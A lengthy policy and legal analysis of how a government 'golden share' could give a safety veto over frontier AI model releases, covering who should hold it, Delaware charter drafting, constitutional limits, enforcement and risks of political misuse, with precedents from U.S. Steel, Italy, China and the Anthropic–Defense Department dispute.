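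A golden share without dividends has the same limitation. It would remove the $2 billion loss in the example above, but the government would still collect taxes from the developer and its employees. It might also buy the developer's models for its armed forces, or fear that a delay would help China. Millions of voters own the company's shares through their pensions. Another department could also hold an ordinary stake. Mallaby and his co-host, Rebecca Patterson, discussed 30 announced government investments worth $26.7 billion, spread across several departments, with no single official accountable for all of them.

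Other incentives could make the holder too quick to block a model. Avi-Yonah warns that voters may blame the government for failing to stop serious harm caused by an AI company in which it owns shares. A golden share would make that blame more likely, because an official would have had an explicit chance to object. Nobody can easily prove that a blocked model would have been safe, so a holder who cared mainly about avoiding blame would block too much.

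Drafters can remove the most direct conflicts of interest. They can bar the holder and its staff from owning shares in any AI company and from working for one for some years after they leave the role. They can also put any government stake in separate hands. After the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it placed the resulting stake of nearly 80% in a trust with three independent trustees, to keep ownership of AIG separate from its work on monetary policy and bank supervision. But the trustees held the shares for the Treasury's benefit, so the government as a whole still gained when AIG recovered.

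### Comparing the holders

A court-supervised trustee is another possible holder. The trustee would own the share for a purpose set out in a trust agreement, and a court could enforce the agreement or replace a trustee who broke it. American security rules already use private trustees in a similar way when a foreign company buys a defence contractor. The government may require the buyer to hand its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. A judge can tell whether a trustee ignored the evaluator's report or took a bribe, but is less able to tell whether the trustee interpreted the report well.

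| Holder | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Speed | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Low, relies on advisers | Very low | Elections | Fast if interested | Very hard between elections |
| Minister | Moderate, has a department | Low | Parliament or Congress | Fast | Easy for the head of government |
| Independent agency | High if well funded | Moderate abroad, low in the US | Published decisions, legislature | Moderate | Easy for a US president |
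| Court-supervised trustee | Depends on staff | High | Court | Moderate | Only for breaking the trust's rules |
| Foundation | Depends on its board | High from government, often low from the company | Weak | Moderate | Usually only by its own board |

No single holder does well on every criterion. The foundation and the trustee are the hardest for a president to influence, but the public has little control over either. If the government keeps the power to choose them, American courts may treat them as part of the government. The Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak this way in a 1995 free-speech case, because the government had created it for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its board.

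Requiring both an agency and a trustee to agree before blocking a release would combine some of the strengths of each. The agency could examine the evaluator's findings and propose an objection, which would take effect only if the trustee approved it. The president could still pressure the agency, but he could not use the share for political purposes unless the trustee cooperated. The trustee could not start an objection alone, so an unelected trustee could not stop a release that the government wanted to allow.

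This arrangement would also block fewer dangerous models. Suppose each body recognises 80% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree to block a model, they block 64% of the dangerous models and only 1% of the safe ones. If either can block a model alone, they block 96% of the dangerous models but 19% of the safe ones.

Both bodies would read the same evaluator's report and often make the same mistakes, so adding the trustee would change these figures less than calculated. The trustee would mainly protect against bad motives. To do that, it needs to check only that the evaluator found a listed danger and that the objection relies on that danger, which doesn't require understanding biology better than the agency does.

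The two holders must also be independent of each other. When Trump is not president, U.S. Steel needs consent from both the Treasury and Commerce departments, but the same president can dismiss both secretaries. Requiring both consents also makes a veto easier to use, because either department can block a decision alone. A safety share should instead require both holders to sign an objection.

Because getting a second signature takes time, the agency should have to send its proposed objection to the trustee at least five days before a 21-day standstill ends. When a developer plans to publish weights, the trustee could also be allowed to extend the standstill once, by ten days, and publish the reasons, if the evaluator has found a listed danger and the agency has not responded. That would give Congress and the press time to ask why the agency had not acted, but the agency would still decide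 whether to propose an objection.

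## Getting the share into the charter and enforcing it

A government that has found a suitable holder for the share still has to get it from the company's owners. Britain could write special shares into the charters of companies it was about to sell, and the Trump administration could block Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. The US government has neither advantage over an American-owned AI developer.

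### Ways to obtain the share

Foreign-investment review gives a government little help in obtaining a golden share. Several frontier developers have raised money from state funds in the Gulf, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can examine some minority investments as well as takeovers. But any conditions it imposes must address a security risk "that arises as a result of the covered transaction", according to the statute quoted in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025). If a fund in Abu Dhabi buys 2% of a developer, it might learn some of the developer's secrets, but the purchase doesn't make the next model better at designing pathogens. The developer could also avoid the conditions by refusing the money and finding another investor.

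A developer could issue the share voluntarily if its board proposed a charter amendment and its shareholders approved it. At some companies only a few people would have to agree. Once Anthropic's public sale closes, its seven founders will control 50.1% of the general vote, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet. Founders might accept a narrow veto to reassure customers or avoid a harsher law, as Yandex did.

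A voluntary share is the hardest to challenge in court, but it binds only the developers that agree to issue one. A developer that waits three weeks before publishing weights may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. The charter could reduce this problem by activating the veto only once named competitors have issued the same share. The government would probably have to arrange this, because competitors that agree among themselves to delay products risk breaking antitrust law.

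The government could instead offer something in return. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, using the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and loans it converted into shares, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. It used the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, to take 9.9% of Intel in August 2025.

The law neither authorises nor forbids such a stake. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring the government to take equity or a right to buy it, but the Senate did not adopt the amendment. Intel had fallen behind on its factories, so the Commerce Department might have been able to demand money back. Instead, the department paid Intel sooner and released it from many of its obligations. Harrell thinks the deal probably complied with the letter of the law but not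 its spirit. According to a complaint quoted in RealClearMarkets' *How the Federal Government Turned Intel Into a Puppet* (2026), the department had no authority to "demand, let alone take, an equity stake".

AI developers depend less on federal money than Intel did. In July 2025 the Defense Department offered four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies of this size. The government would have more influence if it offered faster permits for data centres or access to scarce electricity, but the more a company needs the benefit, the easier it is to argue that the government forced it to agree.

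Congress could pass a law requiring every developer above a certain size to issue the share. This would bind unwilling companies and settle whether the government had authority to ask for it. Delaware's legislature could try something similar, because the state's corporation law lets it change the rules for existing companies, but a developer could respond by reincorporating in Nevada or Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* reports that Congress has also considered amending the Defense Production Act to give the president formal authority for government stakes in companies. That amendment would help a president negotiate for a safety share but would not oblige a developer to issue one.

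### Authority and property

If the government negotiated for the share without a new law, opponents could argue that Congress hadn't authorised it. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars agencies from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" without specific authorisation. An objection based on that Act looks weak, because one share with a few vetoes would hardly turn OpenAI into a government agency. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine is a bigger problem, because it requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Blocking the release of the most capable AI models could easily qualify.

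A judge may never hear either objection because, as Harrell points out, a company that has agreed to give the government a stake is unlikely to sue over it. A competitor might sue, or a company that lost a licence because it refused to give a stake, or a shareholder whose holding the government had diluted. A golden share hardly dilutes other holdings, so a shareholder would have to object to the loss of control instead.

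A compulsory share also raises an issue under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Sanders's plan to take half of the developers' stock would probably violate the clause. A golden share takes no profits, but the company would still have to give up a right that belongs to its owners. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest. A developer could argue that this ruling also covers a law requiring it to issue a golden share before it can sell its models.

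The token price of the share might not be enough compensation, because courts look at what the owner loses. If investors thought the veto reduced the value of a $1 trillion developer by 0.5%, the owners could claim $5 billion. Congress would be less likely to owe compensation if it imposed the same restriction through a law prohibiting certain dangerous releases, since courts seldom treat safety rules as takings.

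The government may be on safer legal ground if it bargains for a share than if it compels a company to hand one over. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says stakes obtained through subsidies or regulatory pressure face several legal objections but are "less obviously unconstitutional" than confiscation. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025), however, suggests that the U.S. Steel share was arguably a taking, because the company had to trade part of itself for an approval.

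The closest established test comes from planning law. When an authority demands property in return for a building permit, the demand must relate to the harm the building would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. Courts have not settled whether this test applies to company shares. If it did, a veto over dangerous releases, demanded in return for permission to release, would be more likely to pass than U.S. Steel's promise to stay in Pittsburgh.

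### Free speech

The Harvard Law Review comment on the U.S. Steel share concludes that the share does not impose an unconstitutional condition, because none of its terms appears to restrict companies' constitutional rights. An AI developer has a stronger constitutional objection, since it can argue that publishing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

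If the court did protect weights, the government could not easily get a veto by making it a condition of funding. In 2013 the justices ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS abroad. It may set conditions on the work it pays for, but it may not use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. A defence contract could therefore require tests of the models the military buys, but a veto over what the developer publishes for everyone else would be much harder to defend.

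Procedure would matter too. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to block a film must promptly go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech. The rule suggested earlier for published weights would instead require the developer to prove that its model is safe enough.

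A more cautious charter would make any objection lapse unless the holder sued within, say, five days, and would put the burden of proof on the holder. This would probably let some dangerous models through when tests are inconclusive. For model weights, the charter could put the burden on the developer if it had knowingly waived its free-speech claim when it issued the share, though a court would want to know how freely it had agreed.

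### What a Delaware charter can contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware companies. A Delaware company's board runs its business by default, but the charter can take decisions away from the board or require someone else's consent to them.

Delaware's courts have recently considered how far such restrictions can go. Before it went public, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to get approval from an entity controlled by its founder for 18 kinds of decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget and renaming the company. A shareholder sued nearly nine years later, and a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ruled that these restrictions unlawfully limited the board.

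In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision because the shareholder had waited too long to sue (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026). The delay could defeat the claim only because the company could lawfully have put all of these vetoes in its charter. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), a Court of Chancery opinion, concludes that neither the number of vetoes nor their level of detail makes a charter invalid. The draft list covers six AI decisions, compared with 18 in Moelis.

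Since 2024, a Delaware company can also grant such rights by contract if a charter could contain them, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. The charter is still the better place for the veto because it directly limits the board's powers. Under a contract, the board could still act, and the company would be liable for the breach.

The charter should leave out an exception used in the settlement of the Goosehead case. The insurer's founders had the right to approve various decisions, and the settlement let the board proceed without their approval if it reasonably determined that its duties to the company and its shareholders required this. With that exception in a safety share, directors who feared losing the market to a rival could decide that their duties required them to release a model despite an objection.

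Shareholders should also adopt the duties to give notice and provide evidence as ordinary charter provisions, because Laster doubts that a company can impose positive duties on its board merely by attaching them to a class of stock. Many charters let the board create a new class of preferred stock without a shareholder vote. The board could issue the share quickly that way, but the duties attached to it might not be binding.

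### Protecting the clause from amendment

Delaware law protects a class of shares in much the same way as the company law behind Britain's special shares. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets holders of a class vote separately on any charter amendment that would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of their shares. If the class contains only one share, its holder can block such an amendment.

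This protection covers only rights attached to the share. U.S. Steel's June 2025 charter gave the veto to President Trump and two government departments instead, so the government had to rely on a separate clause requiring consent to amendments. A safety charter should attach the veto to the share and include the definition of a covered model in the share's terms. Otherwise the other shareholders might leave the veto in place but narrow the definition until it covered no models.

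A merger could get around the class vote. Laster describes two Delaware Supreme Court cases about dividends owed to preferred shareholders. In 1936 the court stopped a company from amending its charter to cancel the dividends. Four years later it let another company cancel them through a merger that converted the old shares into a different security. An AI developer could similarly merge with a shell company it owned and convert the golden share into a dollar in cash.

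Experienced drafters prevent this by requiring the class's consent to any adverse change, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In 1998 some preferred shareholders got a vote on a merger that would have eliminated their stock because of those words. The draft list's rule on amendments needs the same phrase and should also cover conversion into another type of company or a move to another state.

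### Void acts and court orders

Under U.S. Steel's charter, an act without the required consent is "null and void ab initio", meaning from the beginning. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that a company cannot approve a void act afterwards or defend it by arguing that the challenger sued too late. If the act is only voidable, it stays in effect until a court cancels it, and the company can do either.

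The *Moelis* ruling makes it less certain that a forbidden release would be void. Under the ruling, an act is voidable rather than void if the company had a lawful way to achieve the same result. A developer could argue that it could have released its model lawfully by giving notice and waiting. The holder could answer that the court also described acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void. The charter should therefore state that the company has no power to carry out a listed decision during the standstill or after a valid objection. The holder should still sue immediately in case a judge reads the clause differently.

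When a release is imminent, an injunction matters more than this distinction. Before granting one ahead of trial, a Delaware judge considers whether the holder will probably win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, and whether that harm outweighs the harm delay would cause the company. In an emergency, a judge can issue a short restraining order within a day or two on less evidence. The company could agree in the charter that publishing model weights in breach of the standstill causes irreparable harm, and Delaware judges usually give such clauses considerable weight.

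If the developer gave no notice, the holder would only have to show that the decision was on the list and that the standstill period had not passed. It would not have to prove anything about the model's abilities. If the developer gave notice and disputed the objection, the judge would have to decide whether the evaluator's finding met the trigger. Executives who ignored a court order could face fines or jail for contempt.

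A developer may find it harder to sue the holder. Nobody can sue the US government without permission from Congress, and an official cannot give that permission by accepting a clause in a charter. Congress has allowed lawsuits against federal agencies, but in 1992 the Supreme Court held that the main law for challenging agency decisions does not cover the president. If a president held the safety share personally, as Trump says he holds U.S. Steel's, a charter clause promising court review might be unenforceable. Requiring the holder to file the lawsuit would largely avoid this problem, because the developer would only have to defend itself.

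### The bankruptcy rulings

American lenders have used private golden shares to stop borrowers from filing for bankruptcy, but judges have refused to enforce some of these vetoes. In *Intervention Energy* (2016), an energy company had defaulted on its debts. Its lender agreed to hold off collecting in return for the right to buy one ownership unit for $1 and a rule change requiring every owner to consent to a bankruptcy filing. The company filed without the lender's consent, and Judge Kevin Carey let the case continue. He ruled that the veto amounted to "an absolute waiver" of the right to seek bankruptcy protection and was void under federal public policy, according to Haynes Boone's *The Fifth Circuit Is Asked to Consider the Validity of the Golden*.

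Two years later a federal appeals court upheld a similar veto held by a real investor. Franchise Services of North America, a car rental company, sold $15 million of preferred stock to a subsidiary of the investment bank Macquarie. The company's charter required the preferred shareholder's consent to a bankruptcy filing, but the company filed without asking because it feared a refusal. It also owed Macquarie $3 million in fees. King (2018), in *In re Franchise Services of North America, Incorporated*, did not believe that Macquarie had invested $15 million just to collect that debt. The court threw out the filing, but it declined to rule on golden shares in general and warned that the result might differ for a creditor with no stake in the company.

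A government's golden share resembles the $1 unit in *Intervention Energy* more than Macquarie's investment. But Carey objected to a creditor using its share to block bankruptcy, which federal policy keeps open to companies in trouble. No comparable policy guarantees a company the right to release an AI model, so the ruling doesn't directly threaten a safety veto. It suggests that drafters should keep bankruptcy filings off the list of actions the government can veto, along with anything else federal law requires or guarantees, such as obeying a court order.

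A developer's model weights could still be dangerous after it went bankrupt. They might be its most valuable asset, and a bankruptcy judge can approve a sale free of many earlier claims, so the golden share might not bind the buyer. A law that applied to anyone who possessed such weights would be more reliable than a clause in the developer's charter.

The Franchise Services veto was also unusually easy to enforce, because a company needs a court to go through bankruptcy and the judge could dismiss the filing. A veto over releasing an AI model would be harder to enforce, because a developer can upload a model without going to court.

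### When a veto makes the holder a controller

Shareholders in a Delaware company can normally vote in their own interest, but a shareholder that controls the company owes duties to it and its other shareholders. If a golden share made the government a controller, investors might sue whenever a veto cost them money, and fear of those lawsuits might deter the government from vetoing a dangerous model.

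A veto alone has rarely been enough to make its holder a controlling shareholder. Macquarie's subsidiary could block Franchise Services' bankruptcy and appoint two of its five directors, and its stock would have converted into 49.76% of the company. King still found no sign that it dominated the board, which had filed for bankruptcy without its consent. She compared this with a 1994 Delaware case in which a shareholder's representative had told the independent directors, "You have to do what we tell you." The directors gave in to the shareholder out of fear, which made it a controller even though it held only 43.3% of the company.

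Laster (2026), in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc*, treats blocking rights as one of many possible signs of control and says a single sign will rarely be enough. In June 2026 another Delaware judge dismissed claims against an investor with consent rights over major company decisions, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses $700 Million Derivative Suit*.

A 2025 change to Delaware law makes a golden shareholder even less likely to count as a controller, because a shareholder without a majority now needs at least a third of the voting power to qualify. A government with a golden share and 5% of the ordinary stock would fall far below that threshold, while the public fund in Sanders's plan would exceed it.

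If an official misused the veto, investors would get little help from the general law, because the holder would not owe them a controller's duty of loyalty. They would depend on the limits written into the charter.

### Notice and access to evidence

The holder can't object to a release it doesn't know about, so the charter should require the company to give early warning when it starts training a model that is likely to be covered, and formal notice when it decides to release the model. A named executive should sign the formal notice and confirm that the version submitted for testing is the one the company will release. If the company later changes the model in a way that could affect the test results, it should have to resubmit the model.

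Delaware's inspection rules would be too slow and too narrow for gathering evidence. A shareholder has to request records for a proper purpose and go to court if the company does not comply within five business days. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited these requests to formal documents such as board minutes, which are unlikely to show how a model performed on a biology test. The charter therefore needs to give the government a separate right of access to test results, records of failed tests, and the model itself.

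Developers may object that this exposes trade secrets. The AI company xAI argued that a California law on disclosing training data took its property without compensation. According to Lawfare, a federal court refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the high-level disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. Full access to an unreleased model is much more intrusive than those disclosures. The evaluator could reduce the risk by testing on the company's own computers and giving the holder only the findings relevant to the trigger. A developer that had accepted these terms in its charter would find it harder to complain that the government had taken its secrets.

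### Staff reports and penalties

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has hidden a bad result or used a covered model internally without notice. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who prepares releases but has no safety role might not be protected from punishment.

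The safety share's terms should let any employee or contractor report a suspected breach directly to the evaluator and both holders, and should cancel any confidentiality agreement that would prevent this. Someone with millions of dollars in company stock may keep quiet if speaking up could cost them that stock, even if the law protects their job. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that could have cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company.

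Penalties have to be large enough to make a secret release unprofitable. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model a month early and would have an 80% chance of getting caught. The fine would need to exceed $625 million, about 200 times New York's $3 million maximum for repeated breaches of its safety law. A contract could set the amount, but Delaware courts refuse to enforce sums meant to punish a company rather than estimate the harm. The government's loss from an early release is hard to estimate, so a fine of this size would be more likely to hold up in court if a statute set it.

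The charter can also make individual executives responsible. Directors who knowingly violate it breach their duties, but any damages normally go to the company, and the company may have no loss to recover if the prohibited release was profitable. Cancelling the bonuses and unvested shares of the people who approved the release would be more effective.

### Subsidiaries and successors

A parent company's charter binds the parent, but a subsidiary is a separate company with its own charter. Goosehead's listed company owns little apart from its interest in the subsidiary that runs the insurance business, so a veto that covered only the parent would have missed most of the important decisions. The consent rights at both Goosehead and Moelis also covered some acts of subsidiaries.

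An AI developer's charter should forbid it to let any company it controls carry out a listed decision without notice. Each subsidiary that can train or run a covered model should also issue its own golden share, since a breach of the parent's charter might not invalidate the subsidiary's actions. Foreign subsidiaries, such as the London company through which Google acquired DeepMind, would need clauses that work under local law.

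Moving the company can weaken a shareholder's rights without changing their wording. One company merged into a New Jersey shell in 2019 after a shareholder started asking questions, according to an opinion published by the legal database Trellis. The shareholders lost their standing to demand records under Delaware law, although one of them later obtained the material through another lawsuit. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, had moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A safety charter should allow such a move only if the new charter contains the same share and the new state's courts will enforce it.

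The draft list already covers moving work to a company without the same share, as would have happened with Embraer's jets. A buyer of the developer's weights should also have to issue the same share before taking possession of them.

### After an unlawful release

A court that declares a release void can order the developer to withdraw the model from its own service, but customers will keep any dangerous instructions the model has already given them.

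The same declaration does almost nothing about published weights. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A Delaware judge could order a developer to take down its own copies and ask others to do the same, but people in other countries could ignore the request.

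The court could still stop the developer from publishing improved versions of the model or software that makes it easier to use. It could also order the developer to give the government its test results at once, so that hospitals or software companies could prepare for the most likely attacks. Fines could help pay for that work and deter further breaches.

A technical lock could prevent some unlawful releases. The developer could keep the weights encrypted and set its publishing system to require two digital keys, one held by the company and one by the trustee. The trustee's key would have to be supplied automatically if the standstill ended without an objection. Otherwise, the company would need the trustee's approval for each release, and the trustee would have more than a right of opposition. The company's engineers would still need unencrypted weights to run the model, so a determined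 insider could copy and publish them without using the system.

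## Keeping a safety veto from becoming political control

An official could use an enforceable safety veto to get something other than safety, because a court order can stop a harmless release as well as a dangerous one. The company may give in rather than lose weeks in court. Governments have used similar powers beyond their stated purpose in several ways, and a charter can prevent some of these more easily than others.

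### How a limited power spreads

A golden share's stated purpose may be so broad that it covers almost anything. In 2023, amid the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, the law professor Saule Omarova suggested that the US government consider a golden share in the most important banks. Hult (2025), in *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*, quotes her description of its "single purpose", which was to give the public a say in how banks manage risk. But nearly every decision a bank makes is about risk. An official could stretch "safety" in the same way at an AI company by calling political bias, lost jobs or dependence on foreign chips a safety problem.

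An official may also get results without formally using the veto. Howard Lutnick kept steel processing going at Granite City with only a phone call, three months after Nippon Steel's chairman, Eiji Hashimoto, had said the golden share would not constrain his company. A threat like this works quickly and leaves a court no decision to review.

A golden shareholder with no real objection to a plan can still demand something in return for consent, as Nigel Lawson did when BP wanted to buy Britoil. A government that finds a veto useful may extend it to new decisions or industries. If the holder can appoint a director, that director takes part in every board discussion, including those on subjects the veto doesn't cover.

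### China's 1% stakes

China has placed government-appointed directors on the boards of its internet companies. In the early 2010s it adopted "special management shares", which let state-backed bodies influence important decisions at technology companies without owning them outright. Hult reports that the state has taken stakes in Weibo, a social network similar to X, and Kuaishou, a livestreaming platform. It has reportedly done the same in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The stakes are usually about 1% and, unlike a British special share, are ordinary equity with extra rights attached.

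Weibo has to disclose its arrangement because its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. The listed company is registered in the Cayman Islands and owns no equity in Beijing Weimeng Technology, the Chinese company at the centre of its business. It controls Weimeng through contracts, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. According to Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), four employees of Weibo or its parent hold 99% of Weimeng, and a company called WangTouTongDa holds the other 1%. The report describes WangTouTongDa only as a third-party minority stakeholder, but the Chinese state backs the company.

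Weibo has told investors that this 1% gives WangTouTongDa one of the three seats on Weimeng's board and a veto over certain decisions about content and some future fundraising. Weimeng and a second company that Weibo controls by contract, together with their subsidiaries, produced 85.9% of Weibo's revenue in 2025. The state therefore took its stake in the part of the group that does most of the business, rather than in the Cayman parent.

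ByteDance is not listed and publishes much less. In 2021 another state-backed company took 1% of its main Chinese unit and appointed a government official, Wu Shugang, to one of the unit's three board seats. TikTok has said that Chinese law requires the stake for a news licence and that the stake does not affect ByteDance's business outside China.

Weibo's terms openly include control over content, so these stakes are not strictly an example of mission creep. They do show that a stake's size reveals little about the power attached to it. Chinese regulators can already order a platform to delete posts, fine it or close it, so a director has little need to veto anything. The seat probably matters more for what the director hears and says in meetings. Outsiders can't see those meetings, so it is hard to tell how much the stakes add to the government's power.

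A government director on an AI developer's board could learn months before a release how the next model will discuss an election. A few remarks at a board meeting might be enough to change the model's answers, without any use of the safety veto. An American director would face a freer press and more independent courts than a Chinese one, but reporters and judges might not find out about the remarks.

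### Italy's golden power

Italy expanded its powers through legislation. After the Court of Justice rejected its special powers in privatised companies, Italy passed a "golden power" law in 2012 that lets the government block certain deals or attach conditions to them without holding a share in the company. Ropes & Gray's *Golden Power 2026* describes the law's spread from defence and strategic assets to energy, transport, telecommunications, financial infrastructure, technology, banking and insurance. Successive emergency decrees required companies to report more kinds of deals. Healthcare and water management also came under the law, according to 9colonne's *EU moves against Italy over expanded use of golden power rules*.

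In November 2024 UniCredit, one of Italy's two largest banks, offered to buy a smaller Italian bank, Banco BPM. The government was a shareholder in a third bank, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which ministers had hoped to combine with Banco BPM. On 18 April 2025 it allowed UniCredit's purchase on four conditions. UniCredit had to:

- stop most of its business in Russia by early 2026;
- avoid reducing the two banks' ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years;
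- maintain their lending to large Italian projects;
- keep up the proportion of Italian securities held by Anima, Banco BPM's fund manager.

The condition on Russia was plausibly connected to national security. The lending conditions look much more like economic policy, because a bank that lends less to Italian shopkeepers does not endanger the state. In a merger between two Italian banks, the government used a power meant to protect security to direct credit and investment.

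UniCredit challenged the conditions, and in July the regional administrative court in Rome annulled two of the four, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit and Banco BPM under special observation awaiting ops decisions*. The court struck down the project-lending condition and the five-year term of the condition on loans and deposits, but upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima. UniCredit withdrew its bid later that month. The ruling had taken about 12 weeks, and by then the merger was no longer attractive enough to pursue.

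The European Commission also objected, sending Italy a preliminary warning on 14 July 2025 that the conditions might breach EU merger law. It could eventually have ordered the government to revoke them. In November it opened a wider case against the golden power law, complaining that interventions "on economic grounds" compromise the free movement of capital (Eunews, 2025). The Commission also thought the law overlapped with the European Central Bank's exclusive powers to supervise banks. Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, had argued that financial security was a matter for national governments alone.

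The Commission gave Italy two months to respond. Italy amended the law on 15 January 2026, and *Reforming the Italian FDI regime*, by D'Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro, attributes the reform to the Commission's case. If the Commission finds the response inadequate, its next step is a formal opinion, after which the case can go to the Court of Justice. The November case is separate from the July warning. A Commission spokeswoman said it concerned the golden power itself, not any particular deal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Golden power EU opens infringement proceedings against Italy*.

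A company charter is harder to extend than the Italian law was. Ministers could add an industry to the law by emergency decree, but the holder of a golden share can't add to the list of reserved decisions unless the company's shareholders vote for it. Shareholders might still agree under pressure, for example if the government offered to approve a merger in return.

### Do state shareholdings always bring interference?

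R Street argues that governments with golden shares "consistently intervene" and that state ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation, cronyism and decline. Its main evidence is three European companies, Renault, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom. The government held ordinary shares in all three, so they are weak evidence about a single share with a short list of vetoes.

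R Street presents Renault as the starkest case. A French law gave double votes to long-term shareholders, including the state, unless a company's shareholders opted out. Renault's board proposed to opt out and keep one vote per share. In April 2015 the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise the state's holding from 15% to almost 20%, which gave it enough votes to defeat the proposal.

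France did interfere at Renault, but it bought the votes it needed. A closed list of reserved decisions would not have prevented that, because a government with enough money can buy ordinary shares in any listed company. The American government's action at U.S. Steel, which R Street calls "nearly identical", differs in an important way, because France had to spend more than a billion dollars to win one vote, while Lutnick's threat cost the government nothing. A golden share makes interference cheaper, which is a better argument against it than the Renault case.

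R Street describes how the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose Airbus jobs after the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006. The company's chief executive called political interference "a poison". But R Street also accepts that Airbus, which European governments created, built competitive aircraft and broke Boeing's dominance, a record that is hard to describe as competitive decline.

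The evidence on Deutsche Telekom is weaker. R Street blames the German state's shareholding for slow broadband and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. But state ownership alone can't explain why Germany fell behind, because the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, Norway's largest telecoms company, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, Telenor's Swedish counterpart.

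Governments don't always use golden shares for political control. Nicholas Ridley gave up Jaguar's golden-share protection without asking for anything in return, Belgium had never used its golden shares in gas companies as of 1998, and Brazil let Boeing's deal with Embraer go ahead. These examples are only limited reassurance, because a government can threaten a company privately and leave no record. If the terms let the holder decide when to use the share, some holders will show restraint and others won't, and the drafter can't know in advance which kind of holder the company will have.

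R Street's most persuasive argument is that people increasingly rely on AI models to form their opinions, so a government that interferes with a developer could influence what millions of people believe. A government that interferes with a carmaker, by contrast, may waste money or protect the wrong factory.

### Pressure without a share

The US government has already put severe pressure on an AI developer in which it held no share. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen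 the surveillance AI would make possible.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them. Hegseth added that the department's other suppliers would never have "any veto power" over the department.

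Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition, according to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label it had never before given an American company.

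Two courts reached different results. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin compared the department's only justification, a four-page memorandum, with what officials had done. Right after the ban, they had continued to negotiate a contract with the company they had portrayed as a saboteur, and told it "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

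On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this could include a company with good motives, because Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

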